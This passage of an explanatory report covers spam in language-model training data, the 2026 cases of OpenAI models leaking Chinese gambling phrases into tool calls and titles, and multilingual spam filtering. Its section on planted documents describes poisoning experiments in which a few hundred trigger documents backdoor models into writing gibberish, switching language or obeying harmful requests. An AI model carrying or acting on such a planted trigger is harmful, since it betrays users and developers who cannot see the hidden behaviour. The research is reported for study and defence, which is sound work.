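| 100 million people | 300 | 3-fold |
| 100 million people | 600 | 1.5-fold |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 1.3-fold |
| 1,000 people, repeated | 100 | None |
| 100 million people, with a marker on useful text | 100 | 2-fold |
| 100 million people, with a marker on useful text | 300 | None |

At the worst rate, a model with 100 million parameters would store about 5 million bits of useful information instead of 100 million. This loss occurred only when the junk was varied. Gambling slogans are more like the repeated junk, which did no harm, while aggregator pages that combine product names and serial numbers in many ways are more like the varied junk. So the slogans may do the least damage to a model's knowledge, even though they leave the clearest traces in a vocabulary. This comparison is only an analogy, because biographies are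 not spam and few real corpora are seven-eighths junk. The experiment also measured stored facts rather than unwanted associations.

The marker was a single special token at the start of every useful biography. The models learned from the training text alone that the facts after it were worth storing. Putting a unique marker on every piece of junk also worked, but Allen-Zhu and Li point out that developers could rarely do this, because junk comes from many different websites. Adding the name of a good source, such as wikipedia.org, is much easier.

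Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried this with real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training, then left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. The method helped at every model size they trained, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

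The domain name also affected the finished model's output. The model wrote less toxic text when en.wikipedia.org was placed before a prompt. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 7.3 percentage points higher with the address of a trivia site than with that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Scrambled addresses also worked in training, so the benefit seems to come from grouping pages by source rather than from the meaning of the names. This suggests that a model can keep patterns in text from different sites separate when it can see which site a text comes from. Most of these runs used a corpus that its makers had already filtered heavily, so they show little about spam.

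Later studies qualify the result. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with full web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion, but that quality scores and topic labels did not noticeably speed up training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) also found that only detailed labels speed up training. Marking pages only as good or bad might therefore help little. A single marker made a large difference for Allen-Zhu and Li, but their junk was far more plentiful and completely useless, which may have made the marker more useful.

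Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used text generated by artificial grammars and found that models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt, but did about as well with longer prompts. Gao and colleagues found that a model trained only on labelled text did much worse when the label was missing, so they dropped the labels near the end of training.

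### Planted documents

A very small amount of text is enough to teach a model an association when someone designs the text to do so. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the training text. Each document contained a piece of ordinary text, then a trigger string, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after the trigger, which in this case was writing gibberish.

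Models of all four sizes learned the backdoor from 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens. Perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict, rose by more than 200 when the trigger was present. A rise of 50 already means noticeably damaged text.

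The team then continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data that included documents that switched from English to German after a trigger. Here too, success depended mainly on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the data. Similar-looking strings did not set off the switch, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of planted examples again mattered more than their share.

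Conditional probabilities suggest why the amount of clean text matters so little. The trigger occurs only in the planted documents, and gibberish always follows it:

P(gibberish | trigger) = 250 ÷ 250 = 100%

Adding clean text does not change this figure, because none of it contains the trigger. It would weaken the link between "insulin" and "casino" much more easily. With ten times as much ordinary text, "insulin" would occur 9,100 times instead of 1,000, and the probability of "casino" would fall from 5% to about 0.5%. Planted documents pair a rare trigger with the same kind of response every time, whereas ordinary spam often uses words that also occur in honest text, and one spammer may put "insulin" next to "casino" while another puts it next to "loans".

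The name of a lottery game is somewhere in between. It is rare outside spam, and other gambling phrases often follow it. The results of Souly and colleagues therefore make it plausible that a few hundred pages could teach even a large model to continue one gambling phrase with another. They give no reason to expect gambling phrases in answers to ordinary questions, which do not contain the trigger. The models in the main experiments had no post-training.

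### When undesirable text helps

Undesirable text may be easier to suppress in a model that has learned to recognise it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of filtered web text from C4. They added posts from 4chan, which made up 0% to 25% of the total in steps of five percentage points, and trained each version twice.

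Models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxic language. Their own output was also more toxic, at least up to a 4chan share of 20%. But after the researchers tried to reduce the toxicity, models trained on more 4chan text produced less toxic output than those trained on less. The scores below are for prompts from a test called ToxiGen, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is better.

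| Method of reducing toxicity | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Steering shifts a model's internal activations away from a direction linked to toxicity as the model writes. Li and colleagues argue that a model with more toxic training text represents toxicity more distinctly, so steering disturbs less of what else it has learned. The results with weak steering support this, because it worked much better on the model trained with 4chan text and reduced both models' ability to predict ordinary text by about the same amount. Strong steering reduced this ability more in the 4chan model, which makes its score of 2.6 less impressive.

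Under steering, toxicity was lowest with about 10% 4chan text and rose with more. The researchers do not expect the same percentage to be best for other models. The versions with 4chan text also trained on more text in total, because the 4chan text was added to a fixed amount of C4.

None of these experiments compares matched models trained with and without natural web spam. The 4chan experiment comes closest, but 4chan posts are not spam. They contain insults and arguments from which a model can learn what toxicity means, whereas a list of lottery names contains little beyond the names and their order. Such a list might still help a model recognise gambling spam. To test the effect of spam, researchers would have to add real spam pages to the training data of one of two otherwise identical models, put both through the same post-training, and count how often each produces gambling phrases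 in reply to ordinary questions.

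## Why have ChatGPT and Codex written Chinese gambling advertisements?

The most likely cause is a combination of two faults. During 2026, several OpenAI models sometimes failed to produce the control text that starts a tool call or ends a message, and wrote other text instead. The vocabulary these models share contains hundreds of Chinese gambling phrases, so that text was often an advertisement. OpenAI has acknowledged the problem but has not published a cause, so this explanation rests on logs that users posted and on what outsiders know about the vocabulary.

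### From the first complaints to the chat titles

One of the earliest dated complaints, *Gpt-5.2 is not following the specified response format, and includes weird tokens*, comes from a developer whose telephone assistant ran on GPT-5.2. On 23 January the model wrote a correct tool call (an instruction for other software) to store a caller's number, then added the Chinese characters 乐盈, which made no sense there. The developer later collected other additions, including 开元棋牌 (the name of a gambling site), the Chinese for "is the software legal", and scraps of Thai, Armenian and Georgian. GPT-4.1 had never done this in the same system.

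The coding agent Codex had the same problem at about that time. In *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 described gambling phrases in both the agent's messages and a file it had edited. The Chinese technology site ifanr later reconstructed the history in *为什么 ChatGPT 总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026) ("Why does ChatGPT keep stuffing porn and gambling ads into titles?"), dating this first Codex complaint to late January and attributing it to GPT-5.3. But Ryan_Rosztoczy1 didn't name a model in the opening post, and the one GPT-5.3-Codex log in the thread is from 20 February.

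According to ifanr, developers who use OpenAI's models in their own products also began seeing the phrases in February. One developer posted *Is ChatGPT hacked?* after asking GPT-5.2-chat-latest to call a tool named "create_hypothesis". The model alternated between the tool's name and different lottery phrases, then repeated only the name until the developer restarted the server.

A developer reported in *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls* that GPT-5.4 made the same mistake in a system that records patients' insurance. The correct insurer and plan type appear in the middle of the junk, so the model had identified what to record. The developer had changed nothing and had first seen the problem a week before the report.

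ifanr writes that by April, Chinese developers treated the advertisements as routine. A user of the forum LINUX DO feared that a company reselling access to GPT had been infected with malware, because lottery advertisements kept appearing. Others congratulated the user, since the advertisements proved that the reseller was supplying real GPT access.

OpenAI's support staff had asked for logs and request numbers on the company's forum, and they kept closing new threads in favour of existing ones. According to ifanr, they first answered directly on 25 July, saying that OpenAI knew of the problem and expected future model updates to solve it.

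The phrases soon reached people who don't write code. From mid-August, ChatGPT users found them at the end of the short titles ChatGPT gives conversations. In one title, "explain Sisyphus happiness" was followed by 娱乐主管 ("entertainment manager"). By August, the phrases were also appearing in Codex's scheduled tasks. In *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text*, a user describes normal progress reports that ended with the scheduler's internal data and then 久久, a word common in the names of porn sites, or 天天彩票 ("lottery every day").

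By September the spam was less common in titles and had almost disappeared from answers, though this is ifanr's impression rather than a count. It had not stopped altogether. A thread on OpenAI's forum about a gambling phrase in a conversation title still had new activity on 27 November.

It is unclear from these reports whether the GPT-6 models have the fault. OpenAI released the first of them in early September, but none appears in the logs described here, and OpenAI doesn't say which model writes the titles. GPT-6 probably still has the spam tokens, since its vocabulary appears unchanged in the test that Willison reported.

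Forum reports also don't show how often this happens, because people post the calls that failed and only OpenAI knows how many succeeded. Together, the logs show that the fault occurred in several models and products, for otherwise unconnected developers.

### One failed tool call, piece by piece

The GPT-5.3-Codex log from 20 February is short and nearly complete. A user working in Japanese asked the agent to help design some software. The agent ended a message with a question about the testing plan, then tried to run a command that prints the date.

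OpenAI published the format its models use for tool calls along with gpt-oss, and the log closely resembles it. Each call has a header with the speaker's role, the tool's address, the name of an output channel (here "commentary") and the type of data that follows (here "json", a common format for structured data). Special tokens mark the boundaries between these parts. They are single entries in the model's vocabulary that don't represent ordinary text, and users don't normally see them.

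| What the format requires | What GPT-5.3-Codex wrote |
|---|---|
| Markers that end one message and begin another | +#+#+#+#+#+ |
| The role and the tool's address | Both, correctly |
| A marker and the channel name "commentary" | մեկնաբանություն, the Armenian for "commentary" |
| A marker and the data type "json" | 天天中彩票不能 ("win the lottery every day cannot"), then "json" |
| A marker and the command | A line break and a valid command |

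The ordinary text is nearly all correct, apart from the Armenian, but every marker is missing. The lottery phrase appears where the marker before "json" should be. The tool software evidently did not recognise the result as a tool call, so it displayed the whole string to the user as part of the answer.

The misplaced Armenian word is one of several such cases. A user of the AI app Alma, who goes by 船长 ("Captain"), posted three lines from the reasoning of Codex models 5.2 and 5.3, all addressed to a tool that runs commands. The channel name is plain English in the second line, but in the first and third it is კომენტary, which begins with the Georgian letters for "koment" and ends in Latin ones. The log from Ryan_Rosztoczy1 has a Telugu version, వ్యాఖ్యary, which adds the same English ending to the Telugu word for "commentary".

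So the models chose a token with the right meaning but from the wrong language. The English ending suggests that the model writes "commentary" in pieces, picks a foreign token for the first piece, and then completes the English word. People who read the reasoning of GPT-5.3-Codex have also noticed syllables from other scripts in the middle of words.

The same thing happens in the titles. ifanr found one about filling in a level of education that ended with the start of the Armenian word for "level", and another about creating a comic that continued with the Kannada word for "picture". Unlike these substitutions, the gambling phrases have no connection with the task, so a single log can contain two kinds of error.

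In all three of 船长's lines, a gambling phrase follows the channel name: 大发快三开奖 (results of a lottery game), 开号网址 ("web address for opening an account") and 彩票直属 ("direct lottery agent"). The second line also begins with some Abkhaz text, and the third with "numerusform", a label from software translation files. The models evidently produced rare tokens of many kinds, and Chinese gambling phrases are the largest and most recognisable group.

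### The overlap with tokens found in gpt-oss

Several of the leaked phrases had already appeared, in the same or similar form, in the study of gpt-oss described earlier. In September 2025, it listed Chinese tokens whose embeddings had unusually high norms. Two of them, 东臣 (perhaps a brand name) and 平台总代理 ("general agent for the platform"), appear unchanged in the GPT-5.2-chat log. Others appear with different endings. For example, 彩神争霸, the name of a lottery site, is followed by "app", "top up" and "invitation code" in the list, but by "official" and common grammatical words in the logs. A Thai phrase for an oath of allegiance, which the study singled out as an oddity, appears in the first Codex log with an extra syllable.

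This overlap suggests that many of the leaked phrases are single tokens. If so, one wrong token choice can produce a whole slogan, without the model having to compose it character by character. This would also explain the appearance of fragments that no advertiser would write on purpose, such as "win the lottery every day cannot".

The developer with the GPT-5.2-chat log unintentionally tested this. ChatGPT could not translate the Chinese when the developer pasted it back in, while Google's Gemini read it easily. ChatGPT also seemed unable to read the Thai words for "read the full text" when they followed an opening bracket, but could read them once the developer deleted the bracket. We would expect this if the bracket and the words form one badly learned token, because deleting the bracket makes the tokenizer split the words differently. The same Thai string, including the bracket, appears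 in the logs from the telephone assistant and the insurance system.

The overlap does not prove that a high norm makes a token more likely to leak. The study selected its list by norm, so a fair test would also have to count leaks among spam tokens with low norms. The norms also come from the input matrix, but a model chooses its next token with the output matrix. Of the two exact matches, GPT-5 translated 平台总代理 correctly in all four attempts and 东臣 in none, so models apparently leak phrases they understand as well as phrases they don't.

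### Why a spam token could win

ifanr explains the titles in two steps. First, the model fails to stop. Titles seem to come from a separate and probably smaller model, because they often arrive before the answer and can be corrupted when the answer is clean. One leaked title included the model's own notes, among them "Wait must Chinese 1-4 words", so it apparently reasons before it writes and can't always keep the reasoning out of the result. Another ended in #+#+#+#+, almost the same string that GPT-5.3-Codex wrote in place of its markers.

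Second, a model that fails to stop must still write something. ifanr assumes that OpenAI removed the spam before training the model, and that the model therefore treats all the spam tokens as interchangeable junk. When the model outputs one of these tokens, it is usually an advertisement because so many of them are.

The first step fits the logs well. Starting a tool call and ending a message both require special tokens, and nearly all the reported spam appears at one of these two points. The second step is too simple, since GPT-5 recognises some of the phrases, but a similar mechanism would still work if the phrases were only poorly trained.

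A model gives each token a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all tokens

The score is the product of the model's current state and the token's row in the output matrix, so a token with a very short row, like the gambling phrases in gpt-oss-120b, always scores close to 0. Suppose that the correct marker scores 20, that 700 spam tokens score 0, and that 200,000 ordinary tokens score −10 because training has taught the model that they don't belong here. The chance of getting any spam token is then about

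700 ÷ e^20 = 1 in 700,000

If something makes the marker unavailable, the ordinary tokens add up to 200,000 × e^(−10), or about 9, against 700 for the spam tokens, which now have a combined chance of 99%. The model has never firmly learned that a lottery slogan doesn't belong in a tool call, which is different from having learned that it does.

These scores are invented, and nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the output matrix of GPT-5.2. The mechanism also predicts that reserved slots, whose rows are even shorter, would score highest just as often, unless OpenAI's software blocks them. But the January report supports the general idea, because the telephone assistant ran at temperature 0, where a model always selects the token with the highest score. The spam therefore had the highest score of any token the model could select at that moment, rather than being an improbable token drawn by chance.

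### What makes the marker fail

The vocabulary alone can't explain the advertisements. GPT-4.1 has the same spam tokens and worked without trouble in the telephone assistant, and GPT-4o had them more than a year and a half before these complaints. Something must have changed in the newer models or in the software that runs them.

One possible cause is a fault in the serving software, which can restrict the tokens a model may choose. The developer with the GPT-5.2-chat log had set the maximum number of tool calls to zero and turned off parallel calls (the use of several tools at once). The developer could not reproduce the spam after removing both settings. The insurance system also had parallel calls turned off. If such a setting blocks the marker that begins a call while the prompt still contains a request for one, the model would be in the same situation as in the worked example. A block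 on the usual tokens might also explain why a model would write "commentary" in Armenian.

This is suggestive but far from proof. A rare fault can disappear for a while after any change. The English word "commentary" also appears in some of the corrupted headers, so it cannot be permanently blocked. And the telephone assistant did not use OpenAI's tool format. Its commands were ordinary text that the developer's own software interpreted, and the model's mistake was to continue after a complete command.

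Some users blamed long contexts. The Japanese-speaking user saw Chinese only in long conversations, and did not see it with Codex 5.2 on the same task. A participant in the thread on scheduled tasks suspected that repeated compaction, in which an agent replaces its history with a summary, makes such errors more likely. But the February failure occurred with about 37,800 tokens in context, or 15% of the 258,400-token window. Titles and telephone calls probably require even fewer. Long contexts may therefore make the fault more likely without being necessary for it.

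The first error in a conversation can cause others, because a model tends to continue a pattern it has already written. edhiblemeer's *Claude Code (Opus 4.8) Silently Corrupts All Tool Calls* describes such a loop in an Anthropic model. In long sessions, the opening of each tool call turned into an ordinary word such as "count" or "court", and the model then copied its own broken calls as if they were the correct format. The endless repetition from GPT-5.2-chat looks similar. OpenAI's models can also leak control text without any spam. *Unexpected reference tokens appearing in assistant output* describes GPT-5.2 showing customers its internal citation markers. Broken control text is evidently a wider problem than spam, and the vocabulary influences what text appears in its place.

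Another suggestion, from a Chinese user in the Codex thread, is that OpenAI fine-tuned its models on polluted data. New training data could explain why the trouble began with particular models. But ordinary spam pages contain no tool calls, so training on them would not teach a model to put a lottery phrase between a channel name and "json". Corrupted tool calls in the training data would explain this better, and they could have got there if OpenAI trained newer models on transcripts from older ones. The newer models would then have learned the error as part of the format, which would also explain why the same Thai string appears in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. There is no direct evidence for this, and only OpenAI could check it.

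Faulty text encoding, which one programmer proposed as the cause of the GPT-5.4 case, is much less likely. Encoding errors produce garbled symbols, not correctly written lottery slogans that match entries in the model's vocabulary.

The developer had good reason to ask whether ChatGPT had been hacked, but a fault inside the model explains the advertisements with fewer assumptions. The account showed no sign of intrusion, the model's instructions contained no Chinese, and the model had not searched the web. These facts rule out some ways an outsider could have planted the text, but not a breach at OpenAI itself. An intruder there would have had to choose phrases already in the model's vocabulary, mix them with Armenian and Telugu words for "commentary", and place them where they broke the customer's software.

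Hidden advertising is an implausible explanation for similar reasons. A user on OpenAI's forum linked the phrases to the company's plans to show advertisements in ChatGPT. But most people who reported the phrases can't read Chinese, few of the phrases include an address that anyone could visit, and online lottery platforms are illegal in mainland China. Some of the text, such as the Thai for "thirty-one", doesn't advertise anything.

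### DeepSeek's stray character

DeepSeek's V3.1 model had a comparable fault that didn't involve gambling phrases. In August 2025, users found that it inserted the character 极 ("extremely") in the middle of code, which could stop a program from running. They guessed at the cause, but nobody established it. In September, DeepSeek released an update, V3.1-Terminus, which, according to TechNode, reduced rare character errors and unwanted mixing of Chinese and English.

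极 is common in any Chinese corpus, so a token doesn't have to be rare or poorly trained to turn up in the wrong place. DeepSeek's vocabulary also has no recognisable gambling slogans. Without such slogans in their vocabulary, OpenAI's models might still have broken their tool calls, but users would probably have seen stray characters and foreign words instead of lottery advertisements.

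## What do spam filters cost in different languages?

Every spam filter removes some good text and leaves some spam behind. These errors matter more in languages that have a lot of spam or little text to spare. Many filters also rely on rules written for English. Researchers have good evidence on whose text the older filters removed and on how filtering changes models' test scores, but little on spam itself, since hardly anyone has measured what share of gambling or pornographic pages each method catches in several languages.

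### The same filter in two languages

Suppose a developer runs a spam filter on a million pages in each of two languages. The filter catches 90% of spam pages and wrongly removes 5% of good ones. Spam makes up 2% of the pages in the first language and 30% in the second.

| | 2% spam | 30% spam |
|---|---|---|
| Spam pages | 20,000 | 300,000 |
| Good pages | 980,000 | 700,000 |
| Spam removed (90%) | 18,000 | 270,000 |
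| Good pages removed (5%) | 49,000 | 35,000 |
| Good share of what it removes | 49,000 ÷ 67,000 = 73% | 35,000 ÷ 305,000 = 11% |
| Spam share of what it keeps | 2,000 ÷ 933,000 = 0.2% | 30,000 ÷ 695,000 = 4.3% |

In the first language, good pages outnumber spam 49 to 1, so even with a low error rate, nearly three quarters of the pages the filter removes are good. In the second language, most of the pages it removes are spam, but the share of spam in the remaining text is still 20 times that in the first language's. The filter would have to catch about 99.5% of the second language's spam to make the remaining text equally clean.

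Losing 5% of the good pages does little harm in English, where another page usually covers the same subject. A language with only 10,000 pages and 2% spam would lose 490 good pages to remove 180 bad ones, and some of the 490 might be its only pages on a subject. This example assumes that the mistakes are random, but real filters tend to repeat the same mistake, so they can remove most of a language's pages on one topic.

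Language identification has the same problem. A small language makes up a tiny part of the web, so pages misfiled from a larger language can easily outnumber its own. To correct this, *FineWeb2* listed words that are common in one small language and rare in others. It dropped documents that contained none of these words, unless the web address suggested the right language.

Native speakers then checked random samples of 2,000 documents. The published percentages imply that only 42 of the documents labelled as Gilaki, a language of northern Iran, were in Gilaki. The filter cut the sample to 147 documents and kept 40 of those 42, but 73% of what remained was still in another language. It did worse on Moroccan Arabic, where it kept 31 of 35 correctly labelled documents along with 718 mislabelled ones.

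### Lists of banned sites and words

The filter that takes the least computation checks a page's address. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) blocked 4.6 million domains and also scored each address by the suspicious words in it. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which describes a later edition of OSCAR, used a list that schools use to restrict internet access. The list has separate sections for adult sites, gambling and other themes, and its maintainer updates it two or three times a week. OSCAR's adult-content filter is based on the adult section, which has about 3.7 million entries. The blocklist in *FineWeb2* also targets adult content, so it may let many gambling sites through.

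A domain blocklist works badly against hijacked pages. If it omits a university's domain, the casino pages on that site get through, but adding the domain also removes the university's own pages from the corpus. Many of the defaced Indonesian pages were on academic or government sites, which a developer would especially want to keep. Scoring the words in an address helps when the attacker has put "slot" or "casino" there, but not when the address is a string of random letters.

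A banned-word filter checks a page's text, but one word is weak evidence of what the page is about. C4 and mC4 exclude any page containing a word from the obscenity list, which was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 without this filter to see what it had removed.

The word list had removed 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but those documents held 21% of the text. On average, they were more than three times as long as the documents that stayed, probably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by topic, and only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, law and politics.

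The list was more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. In a small sample that the researchers read, 22% of the removed documents with the word "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were inoffensive or not sexual. The list also removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

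A program trained on 60 million tweets and US census data assigned these dialects, so the figures describe the language of a page rather than its author. The program may mislabel web pages because they differ from tweets, but mislabelling is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using such lists.

Removing this text also does little to keep out gambling spam, but developers still use the list. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) takes rules from C4 and refers to the Portuguese edition of the list. A word list may do more damage in a language without spaces between words. In Chinese, a simple search for 性 ("sex") would also flag 可能性, the ordinary word for "possibility".

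### Rules written for English

Other filters measure features of the text, such as repeated phrases, average word length, or lines that end without punctuation. These filters are better suited to spam, because keyword lists repeat themselves and seldom form sentences. But a spammer can dilute the repetition with copied text. The 67 copies of 大发快三 on the news page in mC4 take up 268 characters, which would be more than a quarter of a 1,000-character page but less than 3% of a 10,000-character one.

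The right limits also depend on the language. A rule that words must average at least three characters would reject nearly all Chinese prose, because most Chinese words have one or two. *FineWeb2* tested several ways to adapt English limits in nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. It trained 207 small models, each on 29 billion tokens of one language, and ranked the methods by the models' test scores. In the table, a lower average rank is better.

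| Rules | No filter | English limits | Best adapted limits | How the developers set the adapted limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line endings and line length | 7.00 | Not tested | 3.00 | Each limit rejects the worst 10% of the language's Wikipedia |
| Word length and share of letters | 6.33 | Not tested | 3.22 | Each limit rejects the same share of text as the English limit does in English |
| Repetition | 6.22 | 4.22 | 2.22 | Each limit is as far from the language's average as the English limit is from the English average |

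The developers didn't train models with the English limits for the first two groups of rules, because a single filter would have removed more than 75% of the text in at least one language or removed nothing. For repetition, the English limits worked better than no filter but worse than the adapted limits. Both sets of limits removed about a quarter of the text on average, so the adapted ones probably did better because they removed different documents.

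The method for repetition measures how far the limit is from the average in standard deviations, which show how widely the values spread. Suppose repeated phrases fill 5% of an average English page, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the limit is 15%, which is two standard deviations above the average. In a language with an average of 8% and a standard deviation of 6 points, the matching limit is 8 + 2 × 6 = 20%.

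Even with adapted rules, the limits chosen for the first two groups removed 40% and 47% of the text on average, and much of that was probably not spam. Each limit in the first group would by design reject a tenth of the language's Wikipedia, or of a substitute corpus if it has no Wikipedia, which is twice the error rate in the worked example. Yet the models improved overall. In longer runs of 350 billion tokens, the full set of filters raised the average score from 18.0 to 21.9 in French and from 22.1 to 24.2 in Arabic.

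A rule can also fail because the text used to set it is dirty. *FineWeb2* requires each document to contain at least two very common words of its language, which helps remove bare keyword lists and text in the wrong language. At first this rule removed almost nothing from the Dagbani corpus. Dagbani has about a million native speakers and little presence online, but the corpus had two terabytes of text, most of it English and German. The developers had taken the common words from the Dagbani Wikipedia, which contained many untranslated English articles, so their list included English words. After they cleaned the Wikipedia text and made a new list, the rule removed more than 99% of the corpus.

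The minimum confidence score required from a language identifier also needs to vary by language. Models for Arabic and Russian did best with a threshold above 0.8. For Swahili, even a threshold of about 0.3 removed 64% of the documents, and it gave much better results than no threshold. The developers' formula for setting the threshold automatically gave good values for seven of the nine languages. For Hindi, the best results came from removing 5–10% of the documents, but the formula's threshold removes more than 20%.

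### Scores from trained models

A developer can also train a language model on clean text, such as Wikipedia, and measure its perplexity on each web page, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. A bare list of lottery names should have high perplexity. But slang, poetry and dialect can too, and a news article that a spammer has copied has low perplexity because it is real prose.

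Perplexity can differ sharply from other measures of quality. *Gaperon* (2025) presents French and English models whose developers sorted French web text both by perplexity and with a classifier trained to recognise good writing. Of the 715 billion tokens they kept, 327 billion (46%) had the classifier's highest rating but were in the middle group for perplexity. The developers would have lost these tokens if they had kept only the best perplexity group.

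A quality classifier learns from examples of good and ordinary pages. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 100,000 good documents per language, including exam questions, encyclopedia text and conversations with chat assistants. They paired these with an equal number of random web pages. An existing multilingual model turned each document into 768 numbers, and a small neural network learned to separate the two sets. A developer can then use the network to score every page in a corpus and keep, for example, the top 10%.

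In a test on 10,000 documents, *Gaperon*'s classifier gave a low rating to 63% of the 1,462 that a larger language model had rated as low quality, and to 2.8% of the rest. A filter that dropped only the low-rated documents would therefore lose fewer good pages than the hypothetical filter in the worked example but miss nearly four times as much bad text. These figures measure agreement between two models about quality in general, so the classifier may do better on obvious spam. However, it can miss spam on long pages because it scored only the first 512 tokens of each document, so gambling phrases at the end of a long article could not affect the score.

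Several projects have extended classifiers beyond English. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) used classifiers for 20 languages to select a dataset, FineWeb2-HQ, from the FineWeb2 corpus. According to Turki and colleagues, models trained on 15% of the tokens matched models trained on all of them. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) used language models to judge educational value in 35 languages. Its method did better than simple rules and also worked in languages it wasn't trained on.

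A language with too few good examples may therefore be able to use a classifier trained on other languages. Turki and colleagues trained one on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and used it to select French text. A model with a billion parameters scored 41.5% after training on that selection, 40.9% when the classifier was trained on French instead, and 39.5% without a filter. The first two scores are too close to rank, since changing only the random sample used to train a classifier could shift the French score by 0.8 points. The classifiers may also respond more to shared formats, such as the layout of an exam question, than to good writing.

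The tests used to measure the benefits are also mostly exam questions. Turki and colleagues took some of their good examples from two sets of exam questions, multilingual MMLU and INCLUDE, and they also test on versions of both. Part of the improvement may therefore come from selecting text that resembles the tests.

An experiment in *Gaperon* shows how strong this preference can be. The developers hid 35 test questions with their answers among 99,965 web documents and ranked all of them with four classifiers. DCLM, a classifier used to filter data for the open model OLMo 2, placed every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, in the top 5%. If a corpus already contains leaked test questions, keeping only that 5% makes them about 20 times as common. *Gaperon*'s own classifier, trained on general writing quality, gave the questions little advantage. But the *Gaperon*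 models scored lower on standard tests than many competitors, so avoiding this preference may make a model look worse when developers compare models.

A classifier trained to find educational text can remove casino pages, but it also removes most other writing. *DAiSy* (2026) applied a strict cutoff for educational scores to the French, German, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian parts of FineWeb2, and only 1.56% of the documents passed. That still left 39 billion tokens, enough to train a small model. Basque has 1.6 million documents in FineWeb2, so the same rate would leave it with about 25,000.

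### Why copies are hard to judge

How easily spammers can escape deduplication by varying their copies depends on the method. *FineWeb2* uses MinHash, a common method for finding near copies. It breaks each page into overlapping sequences of five words and calculates short numerical fingerprints from them, so that two pages with many sequences in common are likely to have matching fingerprints. With the settings in *FineWeb2*, the chance that two pages match is

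P(match) = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

where s is the number of sequences the pages have in common, divided by the number of different sequences in the two together.

Suppose a spammer makes two copies of a 500-word article and inserts advertising words at different random positions in each. With one insertion per 100 words, the similarity s is about 0.84 and the method matches the copies 98% of the time. With one insertion per ten words, s falls to about 0.24, because each insertion breaks four of the original sequences. The chance of a match is less than one in a thousand, although a person would see at once that the two pages contain the same article.

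The number of exact copies of a page doesn't show why it was copied. A thousand sites may carry the same text because people value it, as with a law, a hymn or a news agency's report, or because one advertising network controls them all.

TxT360, an English corpus, was built on the assumption that copies are a good sign. Deduplication first reduced each group of copies to one document, which was then repeated in the training data according to the number of copies. A document with two to five copies appeared three times, and one with more than a thousand appeared ten times.

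*FineWeb2* found that this favors the wrong pages. In French, its quality filters removed an unusually large share of the documents with no copies and of those with the most copies. They removed a smaller share of the documents in between, and most other languages checked showed a similar pattern. *FineWeb2* therefore groups documents by number of copies and bases the number of repeats on each group's removal rate. The group with the lowest rate gets a weight of 10, any group above the overall average gets 1, and the rest fall in between. If the lowest rate were 20% and the average 40%, a group with a rate of 30% would get about 5.5.

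This further raised the average score from 21.9 to 23.6 in French and from 24.2 to 25.2 in Arabic. But the method inherits the filters' mistakes. If a spam network copies one respectable article to 200 sites and adds a few casino links, the page may pass every rule. If duplicate groups of that size usually contain good text, the developer will then train on the page several times.

Deduplication also takes a lot of computation, so developers may do less of it in the largest languages. Oepen and colleagues compared documents across all crawls for most languages in HPLT 3.0. For English, Russian and Chinese, they looked for copies only within each crawl, to save computation. A Chinese spam page that stayed online for a year could therefore appear in the corpus several times.

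In the other languages, the more thorough search worked well against ordinary copies. On average, 73% of text segments were unique, up from 52% in the previous version, and repeated Wikipedia pages largely disappeared from the most common phrases. This may partly explain why betting and adult phrases became more prominent, since removing identical pages raises the share of spam that varies from copy to copy. But the new version draws on much more of Common Crawl, which could also explain the change.

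### How strict should a filter be?

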